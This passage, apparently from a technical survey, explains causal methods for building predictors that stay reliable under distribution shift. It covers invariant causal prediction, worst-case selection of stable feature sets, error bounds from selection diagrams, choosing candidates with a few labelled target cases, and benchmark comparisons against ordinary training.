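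Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for such cases. For each feature set, it checks whether any coefficients give Y minus the weighted sum of the features the same distribution in all environments. The 95% guarantee still holds, but the computation is much harder because ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficients.

### Errors in the invariance test

A weak test that keeps too many sets makes ICP return fewer causes, or none. It can be dangerous for the subset search, which may choose a wrongly kept set because such sets often predict well in the sources.

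Large samples do not help if the test compares the wrong quantities. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, Y's effect on a feature is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. When we predict Y from this feature, the slope is 0.4 in both environments, so a test that compares only slopes keeps the feature. Comparing the error variances would reveal the change, since the variance is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second.

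Zhang and colleagues show that ICP's faster test has its own flaw. In their example, A causes Y, and B is a noisy copy of A. The slope of Y on B is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. The pooled regression has a slope of 0.5, which leaves residuals with the same distribution in both environments. The test therefore accepts both {A} and {B}, and ICP returns nothing. To avoid both problems, Zhang and colleagues require the coefficients and the expected squared error to match across environments.

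Tests can also reject too often, which undermines ICP's guarantee because the true set may be among those rejected. Patel measured how often five nonlinear tests rejected the true direct causes in simulations with 10 features, five environments and 2,000 samples, where the rate should have been 5%. A test that compared patients with similar predicted values rejected the true set 49% of the time when the relationships were linear. The generalised covariance measure of Shah and Peters almost always rejected it. That test has to estimate the probability of each environment from the features, and after strong shifts the features nearly determine the environment. The test that Patel adopted rejected the true set 6% to 9% of the time. Large differences between hospitals therefore make invariance harder to test, although they also make it more informative.

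Patel also simulated data with 1,000 features, four of which were direct causes, reduced the features to a pool of 10, and ran the complete search on that pool. With 500 samples, the test kept an average of 25 of the 210 possible sets of four, and the intersection was empty. With 1,000 samples, the intersection included an average of 0.38 false causes per run, because the test sometimes rejected the true set. With 2,000 samples, the test kept four sets, and the intersection contained 41% of the direct causes on average and no false ones. These figures are rough because there were only eight runs at each sample size.

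### How hard the search is

Nguyen and Sabuncu put the practical limit of ICP at about 20 features. Peters and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first is to stop the search once the empty set passes, or once the sets that have passed have no feature in common, because the answer is then empty and further tests can't change it. The second is to select the features that help predict Y in the pooled data and search only among those. If this selection keeps all the direct causes with 95% probability, the overall guarantee drops from 95% to 90%.

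Gu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find invariant feature sets in every case unless P = NP. Even with two environments, linear relationships and unlimited data, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. They prove this by translating a logic problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, into the correlations of two environments. Each valid choice of values corresponds to one invariant set, so a fast way to find invariant sets would also solve the logic problem quickly.

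The problem remains hard when a maximum invariant set exists, when each feature correlates with only a few others, or when all the non-invariant sets are far from invariant. In ordinary regression, fast methods can predict well even if they select the wrong features. But in this problem, if P ≠ NP, the error of any fast method can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows.

These are worst cases, and many real problems may be easier. Zhang and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, which combines yes-or-no choices (whether to include each feature) with continuous quantities (the coefficients). They look for a set of features with low prediction error and little difference between environments. The solver first allows features to be partly included, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the best possible score. If the bound for a group of sets is worse than the score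 of the best set found so far, the solver skips that group. A completed search proves that no other set scores better, and if the search stops early, the solver gives a limit on how far its answer could be from the best.

The exact solver was tested on 10 to 50 features, with three environments of 200 samples each and a limit of 180 seconds per run. Its running time rose quickly with the number of features. A simpler search that adds or removes one feature at a time was much faster and about as accurate, though it cannot prove that its answer is the best. This simpler search was also run on up to 100 features, with 10 environments of 500 samples each, and below 50 features it was the fastest of the methods compared. ICP took more than 10 seconds even when restricted to 10 preselected features.

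Zhang and colleagues also have a faster way to find the features that ICP looks for. For each feature, their method finds the most invariant set that leaves it out. If even this set is clearly not invariant across environments, the feature must belong to every invariant set. This takes one optimization per feature instead of one test per subset. In simulations with 10 features, the method found more true causes than ICP and kept false ones below the 5% limit.

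A proof of optimality applies only to the score on the source data. If the sources differ only in X₁, the solver can prove that using all four features is optimal even though the error in the target will grow with t².

### Choosing between this route and a graph

Searching for invariance is attractive when there are several labelled sources, nobody knows which mechanisms will shift, and the target will probably differ from the sources in the same ways that the sources differ from one another. It relies only on tests between Y and the environment, so a wrong edge among the features cannot affect the result.

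With a single source, only the graph helps. It is also the better option when we expect a shift that the sources never contained. When the sources differ only in X₁, I-SPEC can certify {X₁, X₂, X₄} if we declare that X₁ and X₃ will shift, but nothing if we also declare X₂. The user then learns that the data cannot guarantee protection against this shift, whereas the subset search returns all four features without warning.

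ICP returns nothing in two situations that call for different responses. In one, some sets pass but have no feature in common, as in the chain from A to B to Y. These sets may still include good predictors. In the second row of the table of source shifts, for example, ICP returns nothing although the best passing set is the stable blanket. The passing sets can then be kept as candidates to choose among later using target data.

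If no set passes, not even the empty one, the likely reasons are that the environments act directly on Y or that Y shares a hidden cause with one of its direct causes. Adding features may help if they include the missing variable, but a larger sample of patients will only make the rejections more certain.

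## Choosing when several candidate predictors remain

A search for stable predictors often leaves several candidates. I-SPEC and the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues both choose the one with the lowest error on held-out source data, which can be a poor guide to error in the target. To choose more reliably, we need sources in which every relevant mechanism varies, a diagram of what may differ in the target, or some labelled target cases.

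### The smallest worst-case error

In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) choose the predictor with the smallest worst-case error. They assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the mechanism of Y never changes. The mechanisms of the features in the shift set M may change arbitrarily, and the remaining features form a set S. Every subset S′ of S gives a predictor based on P(Y | S′, do(M)), the kind of interventional distribution that Subbaswamy and colleagues use, so ten features in S give 1,024 predictors.

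Using all of S seems the obvious choice, since it uses the most information. Liu and colleagues prove that it has the lowest worst-case error under a condition that we can check on the graph:

1. Find the direct effects of Y whose mechanisms shift.
2. Find the descendants of these effects, leaving out the effects themselves.
3. Check that Y has no arrow to any of these descendants.

When X₁, X₂ and X₃ shift in the five-variable example, X₃ is the only shifted effect of Y, and it has no descendants, so the condition holds. Conditioning on X₄ and intervening on the other three features gives the same predictions as conditioning on {X₁, X₂, X₄}. In general, the condition holds exactly when the interventional distribution reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution in this way. The worst-case theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues then applies.

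If X₃ also affected X₄, the condition would fail. The interventional distribution would still be the same in every environment, but its prediction error might vary. Liu and colleagues prove that using all of S can then be worse than using none of it.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose 25% of patients have an infection (Y). Without a fever-reducing drug, all infected patients and a third of the others have a fever. With the drug, nobody does. Hospitals differ in who gets the drug, so M contains the drug and S contains only fever. The distribution P(Y | fever, do(drug)) gives a risk of 50% to untreated patients with a fever, 0% to untreated patients without one, and 25% to everyone on the drug. These are the expected squared errors:

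| Who gets the drug | Using fever | Predicting 25% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Everyone | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Only infected patients | 0.203 | 0.188 |

In the last row, the drug identifies the infected patients, but the predictor excludes it because prescribing habits vary. The predictor therefore assigns infected patients a risk of only 25%, and a third of uninfected patients a risk of 50%. Under the worst-case rule, we should ignore fever, which means giving up a reduction of 0.063 at the first hospital to avoid an increase of 0.016 at the third. This makes sense only if hospitals like the third are a serious possibility.

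When the condition fails, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst case for each predictor. They prove that, in the worst case, each shifted variable is a fixed function of its direct causes, as when the hospital treats exactly the infected patients. So they train a neural network to set the shifted variables to maximize the predictor's error. At each step, they regenerate the downstream variables using equations learned from the source data.

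### Grouping equivalent subsets

Doing this for every subset would take too long, but many subsets give identical predictions. Liu and colleagues put two subsets in the same group if they share some features that make all their other features irrelevant to Y after we intervene on M. For example, in a chain Y → A → B → C, every subset that contains A gives the same predictions as A alone, and the eight subsets form four groups. A chain of ten features has 1,024 subsets but only 11 groups.

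The algorithm for finding the groups starts with the neighbors of Y. For each choice of which neighbors to include, it works out the graph over the remaining features and repeats the process on that graph. The number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of features if the graph is mostly a few chains, with few features that have more than two neighbors. In a dense graph, there may be too many groups to search.

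The groups depend only on independences, so they are the same for every graph in the Markov equivalence class. The worst-case errors also depend on the direction of the edges around the shifted variables. To orient these edges, Liu and colleagues use several source environments, much as JCI does, and assume that every mechanism that may shift in the target differs between at least two sources. With a single source, we could find the groups but generally not the worst-case errors needed to choose between them.

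In simulations with 20 environments, Liu and colleagues trained on ten and tested on the other ten. They also predicted the severity of Alzheimer's disease in 757 patients, mainly from the volumes of brain regions. Here the environments were seven age groups, four for training and three for testing. The table shows the largest mean squared error in any test environment:

| Method | Simulation, condition holds | Simulation, condition fails | Alzheimer's data |
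|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no protection | 1.34 | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Stable predictor with lowest validation error | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Stable predictor with lowest estimated worst case | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.89 |

The graph learned from the Alzheimer's data violated the condition, so a search was necessary. Searching 25,307 groups instead of 33.6 million subsets cut the time from an estimated 6.4 years to 42 hours. On these data, predictors with a lower validation error tended to have a higher worst-case error. However, the results come from only three random splits, and the method relies on the doubtful assumption that age affects severity only through the measured features.

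### Bounding the error in the target

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an upper bound on the target error of any given predictor, stable or not. The method allows hidden common causes and shifts in the mechanism of Y, but it requires a selection diagram that shows, for each source, which mechanisms may differ from the target. The bound is the predictor's largest target error in any model consistent with the diagram and the source data.

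They show how to calculate it for two binary variables, where X affects Y and a hidden variable may affect both. We can put invented numbers on this using the dosing example. At the first hospital, the creatinine reading (X) is either high or normal, and the pharmacist either reduces the dose (Y) or does not:

| | Dose reduced | Dose not reduced |
|---|---|---|
| High reading | 45% | 5% |
| Normal reading | 5% | 45% |

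The target hospital uses the first hospital's dosing protocol but gets its readings from a second hospital's laboratory, where 90% of readings are high. If we predict a reduced dose whenever the reading is high, we are wrong for 10% of patients. Muscle mass, which nobody recorded, may affect both the reading and the dose.

To find the bound, we sort patients into four types: those whose dose the pharmacist would always reduce, never reduce, reduce only after a high reading, or reduce only after a normal one. With two possible readings, this gives eight combinations, whose probabilities in each hospital are unknown. They have to meet three requirements:

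- In each source hospital, they add up to the observed percentages.
- The four types are equally common at the first hospital and the target, which share a protocol.
- High readings are equally common at the second hospital and the target, which share a laboratory.

The requirements and the error are linear in the unknown probabilities, so a standard linear program can find the largest possible error, 65%. In this worst case, 45% of patients never get a reduction, and all of them have high readings at the target. The 10% of patients with normal readings at the target always get a reduction. Another 10% get one only after a normal reading, so the prediction is wrong for them whatever the reading is. If the diagram ruled out a hidden common cause, P(Y | X) would be stable and the bound would be 10%.

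A 65% bound on the error rate is useless as a guarantee, since a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. Data from more patients at the same hospitals would not lower the bound, because it is high due to the possible hidden cause, not sampling error. We could measure muscle mass, look for a source that shares more mechanisms with the target, or abstain.

Jalaldoust and colleagues start from a single causal graph. If we have only a PAG, the safe approach is to calculate the bound for every graph in the class and use the largest. A class that contained the dosing example both with and without the hidden cause would have a bound of at least 65%. The bound for a class can never be lower than the bound for any one of its graphs, and there may be too many graphs to check.

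For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the tables of probabilities with neural networks. Environments that share a mechanism use the same network for it. They train the networks to fit the source data while making the predictor's target error as large as possible. To find the predictor with the lowest bound, they alternate between simulating the worst target for the current predictor and retraining the predictor to do well on all the targets simulated so far.

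They tested this on images of colored handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether the digit is at least five. The color matched the answer for 90% of images in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed this relationship to change. The estimated worst-case error was 95% for an ordinary classifier and 65% for invariant risk minimization, a well-known method for finding relationships shared by all sources. Their method had an error of 25%, the same as a classifier trained on gray images, but it had the advantage of using the diagram, which showed that the relationship between color and answer might change.

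The bounds were less helpful in a simulated example about Alzheimer's disease, where the mechanism for blood pressure shifted and hidden factors affected both blood pressure and the disease. For two of the three predictors, both of which used blood pressure, the bound was no better than chance. Only the third predictor, which was based on a symptom, had a better bound.

The neural version may also underestimate the worst-case error, because training can fail to find the worst target. In one simulation, it estimated a worst-case error of 90% for a predictor that was wrong only 1% and 4% of the time in the sources. But the equations allow a target in which this predictor is always wrong, because it relies on a feature that shares a hidden cause with Y, and a new mechanism could reverse that feature's values.

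### A list of candidates for each level of knowledge

A worst case may be very different from the target setting where people will use the model. Kostin and colleagues therefore use a few labelled cases from that setting to choose among the candidate predictors. The less we know about the graph and the shift, the more candidates there are.

If we know both, the list contains every separating set to which we cannot add another feature without losing the separation. If several graphs or shift sets are possible, we make a list for each combination and merge them. Suppose that in the five-variable example there are no hidden common causes and the mechanism of Y does not change:

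| What else we know | Candidate sets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The graph, and that X₁, X₂ and X₃ shift | {X₁, X₂, X₄} | 1 |
| The graph only | All sets with X₁ and X₂ | 4 |
| That X₁ causes Y, and that X₁, X₂ and X₃ shift | All sets with X₁ except {X₁, X₂, X₃} | 7 |
| That X₁ causes Y | All sets with X₁ | 8 |
| Nothing | All sets | 16 |

The merged list always includes a candidate that predicts at least as well in the target as any stable set. Kostin and colleagues also add the full feature set, in case the shift is small.

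With no knowledge, the list doubles with every additional feature. With hidden common causes, it can grow exponentially even if we know the graph and the shift set, as we saw earlier. It grows even faster if it must include the best feature set for every possible target, whether or not that set is stable. Suppose Y has d symptoms, each equal to Y plus independent noise, and any of them may shift. For every subset of the symptoms, there is a target in which only the symptoms outside the subset shift, and they shift a great deal. The subset is the best choice for that target, so the list must include all 2ᵈ sets. The list can be long even if only one mechanism can shift. Kostin and colleagues give an example with d − 1 direct causes of Y and a single shifting effect, where the list needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ + 1 sets.

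### Using a few labelled target cases

We could pick the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases. But if all the candidates are bad, we would do better to train on the target cases alone. And if there are many candidates, a bad one may do well on a small sample by luck.

Kostin and colleagues address these problems in two steps. They first train a linear predictor on the source data for each candidate set and split the n labelled target cases in half.

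To guard against bad candidates, the procedure trains a predictor on the first half of the target cases alone and keeps only the candidates whose predictions are close to that predictor's. The mean squared difference may be at most about d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of target cases. Training on the target alone gives an error about d/n above the lowest possible, so a candidate much further from the target-only predictor must be worse. If no candidate is close enough, the procedure returns the target-only predictor.

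On the second half of the data, the method combines the K remaining candidates into a weighted average that favors those with lower errors. It drops every candidate whose predictions differ from the average by more than about (log K)/n, and repeats until no candidate differs by that much. The result is the final average, or the candidate closest to it if pruning would remove them all.

Averaging the candidates is better than picking one because it reduces the upper bound on excess loss relative to the best candidate from about √((log K)/n) to about (log K)/n, where K is the number of candidates and n is the number of target cases. With 16 candidates and 100 target cases, the bound falls from 0.17 to 0.03, ignoring constant factors.

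The main theorem concerns the *excess error*, the amount by which a predictor's expected squared error in the target exceeds that of the best linear predictor there. Let ε be the excess error of the best candidate. With probability at least 1 − α, the excess error of the procedure is at most

min{ C · (d + log(1/α))/n, ε + Δ_max + 3r }.

The first term is the guarantee for training on the target alone, where C is a constant. In the second term, r is the error due to limited source data, and it shrinks as the source sample grows. Δ_max is the largest gap the procedure may fail to detect between the best candidate and another one, and it is at most a constant times ε + (log K)/n + r.

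Suppose there are only two candidates, their target errors differ by Δ, and source data is unlimited. If ε is small compared with Δ, about 1/Δ target cases are enough for the procedure to match the error of the better candidate or the target-only guarantee, whichever is lower. The theorem also requires n to be at least a multiple of d · log d. This minimum does not depend on how low an error we want, whereas training on the target alone takes about d/ε cases to reach an excess error of ε. With ten features and an excess error of 0.01, target-only training takes about 1,000 cases.

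Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can manage with far fewer than 1/Δ cases. There are positive constants c and c′ such that if n ≤ c/Δ, then for every algorithm there is a source and a target for which

P(excess error ≥ Δ/8) ≥ c′.

In the constructed problems, the better candidate has no excess error, so the algorithm's error is higher by at least Δ/8. This holds even with unlimited source data and an algorithm that can combine the candidates in any way. An algorithm that has to pick one of the two does even worse. With 1/(16Δ) target cases, there is a target for which it picks the wrong candidate with probability at least 7/16, close to the 1/2 of a coin toss.

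A simple example shows where 1/Δ comes from. Suppose two equally large groups of patients both have an average outcome of √Δ in the source, and in the target the average has fallen to zero in one of them. One candidate predicts zero for the first group and √Δ for the second, and the other does the reverse. If the outcome has a variance of 1, the average over n patients has a standard error of 1/√n, so a difference of √Δ starts to be detectable when n is around 1/Δ.

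The theory behind the procedure covers only linear regression with bounded variables, and users must choose or estimate the constants that determine how close a candidate has to be.

### Why the size of the shift matters

Suppose we know the graph and the shift set of the five-variable example but not the size of the shift, t. The two candidates are the full feature set, with an error of 1/3 + t²/9, and {X₁, X₂, X₄}, with an error of 1/2:

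| Shift t | Better candidate | Gap Δ | 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four features | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | All four features | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1.2 | All four features | 0.007 | 150 |
| 2 | {X₁, X₂, X₄} | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 5 | {X₁, X₂, X₄} | 2.6 | 0.4 |

(The last column shows only how the required number of cases scales with the gap. The actual number also depends on constants and on the minimum for the theorem.)

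When the shift is small, causal knowledge helps very little, because the best candidate is the ordinary model with all features, which can be built without it. Around t = 1.2, it takes many cases to tell which candidate is better, but the choice hardly matters.

When the shift is large, unstable candidates have such high errors that a few target cases are enough to reject them. For linear models with additive shifts and no hidden common causes, Kostin and colleagues show that about (log K)/t² cases suffice, subject to the same minimum, where K is now the number of candidates on the list. The resulting error is no higher than that of the worst stable set on the list.

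A large shift does not help us choose among the stable sets, because the errors of {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄} are 1 and 1/2 whatever t is. Knowing both the graph and the shift set does help, because we can then remove {X₁, X₂} from the list before looking at any target cases.

Kostin and colleagues simulated this example with 1,000 source cases and either 4 or 8 labelled target cases. They compared three lists: the two candidates above, the eight sets that contain X₁, and all 16 sets. The results are medians over 3,000 runs:

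- **Small shifts.** The three lists led to nearly the same error, close to that of the source model with all features.
- **Medium shifts.** With 4 target cases, the error rose above the 1/2 of the best stable set, and roughly speaking it rose more the longer the list was. With 8 cases, it stayed much closer to 1/2.
- **Large shifts.** The error approached 1/2 for all three lists, with 4 cases as well as with 8.

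Knowing the graph therefore mattered most for medium shifts and very few target cases. For large shifts, the procedure found a good stable set even when choosing from all 16 sets, though this still required the list to contain one. The theorem probably doesn't apply to samples this small, since each half contains only two or four cases.

Target cases can also settle questions that a PAG leaves open, such as which of the two earlier models is right. In the first, X₁ causes Y and {X₁, X₂, X₄} is safe. In the second, X₁ only measures a hidden cause of Y and {X₂, X₄} is safe. If X₁ shifts by 3, the errors of the two sets differ by 1.2 in the first model and 2.1 in the second, so a handful of labelled target cases may be enough to tell which model is right. If X₁ shifts by only 0.5, {X₁, X₂, X₄} has the lower error in both models, so we don't need to know which is right.

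## Comparisons with ordinary training on real data

Ordinary training pools the sources and uses every feature. Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that this often beats invariance-based methods on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons: stable feature sets usually can't be identified from the sources, and a stable set may predict poorly in the target domain.

### What a fair test needs

To find out whether a stable predictor was worth the effort, we need several baselines:

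- **All features, pooled sources.** We should tune this model as carefully as the stable one.
- **The same prediction for everyone.** A stable model that cannot beat this is useless, however stable it is.
- **Target cases only.** If a method uses 20 labelled target cases, we should compare it with a model trained on the same 20.
- **The same selection method without causal knowledge.** If a procedure does as well when it chooses among all feature sets as when it chooses from a causal shortlist, the benefit came from the target labels and not from the graph.

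The choice of held-out environments matters even more. In the five-variable example, suppose that X₁, X₂ and X₃ shift by 6 in one hospital in 20 and not at all in the others. Averaged over all hospitals, the expected squared error is 0.53 with all four features and 0.50 without X₃, so leaving X₃ out is better. But if we test both predictors at ten hospitals, there is a 60% chance that none has shifted. In that case, the full predictor has the lower expected error at every hospital, 0.33 compared with 0.50, and the test doesn't show how much leaving X₃ out helps when a hospital shifts.

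A useful test includes at least one environment in which a mechanism from the declared shift set is known to have changed, preferably by a lot. It reports results for each environment separately, because an average can hide a model's failure at one hospital. It also keeps data from the target environment out of every step before evaluation. The three-hospital mortality study broke this last rule by using data from all three hospitals to learn the graph.

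### Sixteen tasks that all features won

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the largest comparison so far. It uses 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, most of them from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift. Each task has a natural split into source and target environments.

Nobody knows the causal graph for such data, so they sorted the features by hand, with help from published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The wider class of *arguably causal* features also includes those that may affect the outcome and those where the effect runs both ways. A feature is *anti-causal* if the outcome almost certainly affects it and not the other way round. For diabetes, the causal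 features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

| Task | Source | Target | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Respondents of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High income | US regions except New England | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
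| Death in hospital | Patients with other insurance | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Correct answer in a learning tool | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

For each set of features, they trained between 12 and 23 types of model, tried 50 settings for each type, and selected models by their accuracy on held-out source data. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the source and the target, up to the margin of error. The models with the arguably causal features came next. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome.

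Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. The drop in accuracy from source to target was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with the causal features only for death in hospital, where the causal model achieved this by predicting the more common outcome. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved target accuracy in all five tasks that had them.

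Algorithms did no better than the hand-made lists. Eight tasks had enough source environments for methods such as invariant risk minimization, and none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP identified causes in only one of the six tasks where it could run, and FCI in only one of 14. The only cause FCI identified was high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, the reverse of the direction that Nastl and Hardt consider almost certain. They had sorted continuous variables into five categories so that one independence test would work for all the data. This may have contributed to such errors, because conditioning on a coarse version of a variable does not fully block the paths through it.

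### Were the shifts too mild?

In some of the tasks, the targets may have been too similar to the sources to show an advantage for causal methods. Nastl and Hardt measured how much the relationship between features and outcome differed between source and target, and got 0.01 for lead in children's blood, 0.04 for high blood pressure and 0.10 for diabetes. But the same measure was 1.4 for income and 13 million for unemployment, two tasks based on the same survey with similar numbers of features. These values are hard to compare because they probably depend on the units of the features, but it would be hard to call all of these shifts mild, and models using all features still did better than models using only causal features.

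Where a shift acts matters more than its size. In the unemployment task, the sources contain people with more education and the target contains people without a high school diploma. Two of the anti-causal features are the weeks a person worked in the past year and their usual hours. Losing a job reduces the weeks worked in much the same way with or without a diploma, so these features probably resemble X₄ in the five-variable example, the effect that does not shift. A good stable predictor would keep these features, which a model limited to causes discards.

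Their simulations fit this explanation. They generated data from a known graph and shifted the outcome, the features or the hidden common causes by between 0 and 10. Using all features worked best unless only the effects of the outcome shifted and the shift was strong. In that case, using the causal features worked better, as in the five-variable example.

Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason why ordinary training does so well. If the environments are reweighted versions of one another, they argue, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, which is the covariate shift assumption. If the weights also depend on the outcome, P(Y | X) can change, and so can the best classifier. A flexible model with plenty of data could then be close to optimal in the source and still fail in the target.

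They also point to two cases in which causal methods might be useful. In the first, a model used data from 78 hospitals to predict deaths from pneumonia and identify patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. In the second, models trained on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 got much worse in 2008, when the hospital changed its clinical information system. Models performed surprisingly well after the change if experts had first grouped the different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Both cases involve a specific, known change in a mechanism, which a random choice of regions or schools is unlikely to provide.

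### Were the causal labels wrong?

Some labels are surely debatable, so Nastl and Hardt checked whether mislabeling individual features could explain the result. They removed the causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal set. None of the reduced causal sets beat the full feature set in the target domain, except in the learning-tool task. Adding a feature to the arguably causal set left accuracy about the same or improved it.

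They also drew 500 random feature sets for each of 14 tasks. Again, none did significantly better than the full set, except in the learning-tool task. This check does not depend on anyone's causal judgment, but it is more thorough for some tasks than others. The task on lead in children's blood has seven features and only 128 subsets, so 500 draws can cover nearly all of them. The income task has about 8 million subsets. A random set also tends to leave out many useful features along with a harmful one, so it will beat the full set only if the harmful feature does great damage. The check could easily miss a set that drops just two or three unstable features.

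In the learning-tool task, every random feature set that beat the full one lacked the same feature, the skill the question tests, such as rounding. This skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly, so the one clear gain from removing a feature came from removing a cause. Nastl and Hardt do not give a definite reason for this, but they report that the mix of skills differs greatly between the source and target schools. One possible explanation is that some skills were rare in the source schools, so the models had few examples from which to learn how hard those skills are.

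Missing features are a more serious problem than mislabelled ones. The diabetes data, for example, do not include age, one of the main risk factors. If the age distribution differs between the groups, the environment influences diabetes through a path that no feature can block. The causal features would then be unstable even if every feature were labelled correctly. Nastl and Hardt conclude that real tables of this kind are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, not that the theory is wrong.

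### Is accuracy the wrong measure?

The theorems concern the worst-case target, but the study reports accuracy on only one target per task, and estimating a worst case would take many. The diabetes target also combines several groups into a single figure, so a model could fail badly for one group without much effect on the result.

Accuracy also separates models poorly when one outcome is rare. In the diabetes task, Nastl and Hardt plot target accuracies that all lie between roughly 82.5% and 83.5%, even for a constant model, which gives everyone the same answer. Using all features gave the highest accuracy, but by less than a percentage point. In the income task, the range is about 20 points. Changes in accuracy between source and target are also hard to interpret, because they partly reflect differences in how common the outcome is. The constant model's accuracy changed by 4.7 points for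 diabetes and by 18.4 points for college completion.

These problems do not overturn the main finding, though. Nastl and Hardt got the same results with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both outcomes.

Nastl and Hardt's evidence is strong against the popular shortcut of training only on the causes and expecting the model to perform well under shift. It is much weaker against the methods in the earlier sections, which keep every effect of the outcome that does not shift. Nastl and Hardt did not declare a shift set for any task or certify feature sets from a PAG. FCI's failure to identify causes would not have ruled out certification, since we can sometimes certify a set without knowing which features are causes.

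### A tunnel of light

Researchers built the Causal Chambers, physical devices whose workings they understand, to allow tests on real data with a known causal graph. One is a tunnel with a colored light source, two polarizing filters and several light sensors. It records 41 variables, and experimenters can set 32 of them.

Kostin and colleagues predicted one sensor's reading using eight other variables. They left out the filter angles and other variables, which then acted as hidden common causes. Each of the three source environments had 10,000 measurements. One was the tunnel in its normal state, and the other two each had a change to an unobserved variable. In the target environment, a change to another setting caused a strong shift. The candidates were all the feature sets that passed ICP's invariance test in the source environments.

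Over 50 runs, ordinary training on all features had the highest error in the target, followed by anchor regression, a method that protects a linear model against shifts of limited size, and then a model based on the features that ICP returns. With a small number of labelled target cases, the procedure of Kostin and colleagues, which weighs the candidates against one another, had a low error. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on those cases did worse than their procedure as the number of cases grew.

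They also tried to predict the brightness of the light from photographs taken inside the tunnel. The sources were again three environments, the normal state and two with different camera settings. They fitted linear models to features from CLIP, an existing image model, in three ways: ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and a method that focuses on the worst source. All three gave very similar models with high errors in the target, because the sources were too alike to show which features were unstable. Training on each combination of sources gave 21 candidates. With these and some labelled target images, the new procedure moved successfully between the best candidate and a model trained on the target alone, but picking the apparent winner sometimes did worse than using only the target images. (These results are averages over just five runs.)

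Kostin and colleagues set the constants in their procedure from a noise estimate because this worked best in practice, although it does not guarantee that the conditions of their theorem hold. A user with another dataset may have to work out again how to set the constants.

### Ten genes and no invariant set

The gene expression data are harder and come from human cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. Kostin and colleagues took the ten most active genes, chose one at random as the outcome, and used the other nine as features. They discarded the environment in which the outcome gene itself was suppressed, so the shift did not act directly on the outcome's mechanism. They used untreated cells and three randomly chosen suppressions as the sources, and the suppression that changed the data most as the target.

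ICP accepted no feature set, not even the empty one, even when given only some of the environments. The researchers attribute this to strong confounding by the many genes outside the table and possibly to nonlinear relationships. They therefore had to keep a linear model for each of the 512 subsets of the nine features and choose among them using 5 to 60 labelled target cases.

Because the list includes all 512 models, the experiment no longer tests causal knowledge, so any improvement over the source model must come from the target labels and the selection procedure. The smallest samples are also below the sample-size theorem's minimum, which is about 20 cases for nine features, ignoring constant factors.

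Labelled target cases may nevertheless be the most practical way to improve on ordinary training in hospitals. Kostin and colleagues cite *Domain generalization and adaptation in intensive care with anchor regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) as part of the evidence that a handful of such cases can make causal methods substantially better than models trained on pooled sources. We would again need to give the same cases to a non-causal method to tell how much of such an improvement is due to causal structure.

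### When the outcome's own mechanism shifts

Most of the methods described so far do not handle cases where the environment acts directly on the outcome. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, handle such cases using a variable that the outcome causes through a mechanism that stays the same across environments, together with unlabelled inputs from the target environment.

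Suppose that, among patients of a certain age, a blood marker averages 10 in those with an infection and 4 in those without, in every hospital. In the source hospitals, 20% of these patients are infected. An outbreak that nobody has recorded raises the risk at a new hospital, where the marker averages 7. If p is the share of infected patients there, then

10p + 4(1 − p) = 7, so p = 50%.

The averages of 10 and 4 come from labelled source data, and the 7 comes from target inputs alone. Goddard and Xiang call this environment-label separation, because the part of the formula that varies between environments doesn't involve the labels. An outcome with three possible values would need a second such effect.

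The classifier can also use a symptom whose mechanism has shifted, provided that the symptom and the marker are independent given age and infection. We repeat the calculation separately for target patients with and without the symptom. The average marker level in each group then shows how common infection is in that group, regardless of how the symptom was related to infection at other hospitals.

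This approach relies on the marker responding to infection in the same way at the new hospital. If the analyser there also reads 3 units high, the average is 10 and we wrongly conclude that every patient is infected. Goddard and Xiang's algorithm searches for suitable features by favoring relationships that are the same across the sources, so it also relies on an effect that was stable across the sources staying stable in the target. On simulated data and on the light tunnel, it consistently outperformed both ordinary classifiers and earlier invariance-based methods. The tunnel suits this test because experimenters can change the outcome's mechanism while leaving one of the outcome's effects alone.

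### Which design answers which question

| Design | What the tester knows | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The graph, the equations and the shift | Whether certified sets are stable, for any size of shift and thousands of graphs | Whether real data meet the assumptions |
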